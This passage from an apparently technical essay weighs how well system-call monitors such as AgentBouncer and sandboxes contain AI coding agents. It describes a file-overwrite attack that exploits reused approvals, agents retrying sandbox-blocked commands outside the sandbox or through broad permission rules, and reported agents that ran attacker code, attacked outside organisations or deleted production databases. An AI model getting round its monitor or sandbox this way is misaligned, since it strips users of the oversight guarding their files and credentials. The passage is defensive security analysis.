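Joos and Pradel write that allowed calls "proceed as usual", but they do not say whether AgentBouncer sends a continue reply or completes the call another way. They also do not discuss or test what happens if another thread changes an argument while AgentBouncer is deciding. The 10.59% therefore measures how well AgentBouncer judges requests and is not evidence for or against a race.

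Joos and Pradel do discuss an attack that does not need precise timing. AgentBouncer reuses its decisions for the rest of the run, so if it allows a script and an attacker then overwrites the file, it will allow the new version to start too. They point out that the new script still has to make further system calls to do any damage, and that AgentBouncer checks those. They state that AgentBouncer offers "no formal security guarantees" and recommend combining it with strict access limits.

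### Careless agents and hostile code

Some of these designs take considerable effort to prevent races, which may seem unnecessary if Ana's agent is merely careless. If it misunderstands a task and tries to delete her photo directory, it passes an ordinary path to the kernel, and no second thread changes that path. Even a monitor that uses the continue reply would normally read the same path as the kernel and refuse the call.

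If Ana is only concerned about mistakes, other problems are more likely than a race. She may have forgotten to protect the directory, or the command may run outside the sandbox. For example, when Claude Code's sandbox blocks a command, the agent may retry it without the sandbox. In the manual permission mode, Ana normally sees a prompt first, but a rule that allows every `curl` command also allows a `curl` retry without a prompt. Being able to undo mistakes would also help her. Sandlock can hold back a command's file changes until the user accepts or discards them.

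However, a well-meaning agent can run hostile code, which can try to exploit a race. Joos and Pradel assume that neither the agent nor its language model is malicious, yet the agent ran the attacker's code in 98.53% of the attacks. Some of that code came from a tool or from the project's own tests. Joos and Pradel also cite reports of misguided agents that attacked outside organisations or deleted production databases.

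Races can also happen by accident. A build running in the background might replace a directory with a link while Ana is reading an approval prompt. This is probably rare, because the link would also have to point to a forbidden location.

A monitor with a race is a reasonable way to warn of mistakes if another layer enforces the rule. It is a poor choice as the only protection for Ana's SSH keys if the agent installs packages from strangers. She has little reason to use one for fixed file rules, since a mount namespace or Landlock adds almost no overhead per call and works against both mistakes and attacks. In *How we contain Claude across products*, the developer Willison quotes Anthropic making a similar point about credentials, that nobody can steal them from a sandbox they never enter, whether the cause is a user, the model or an attacker.
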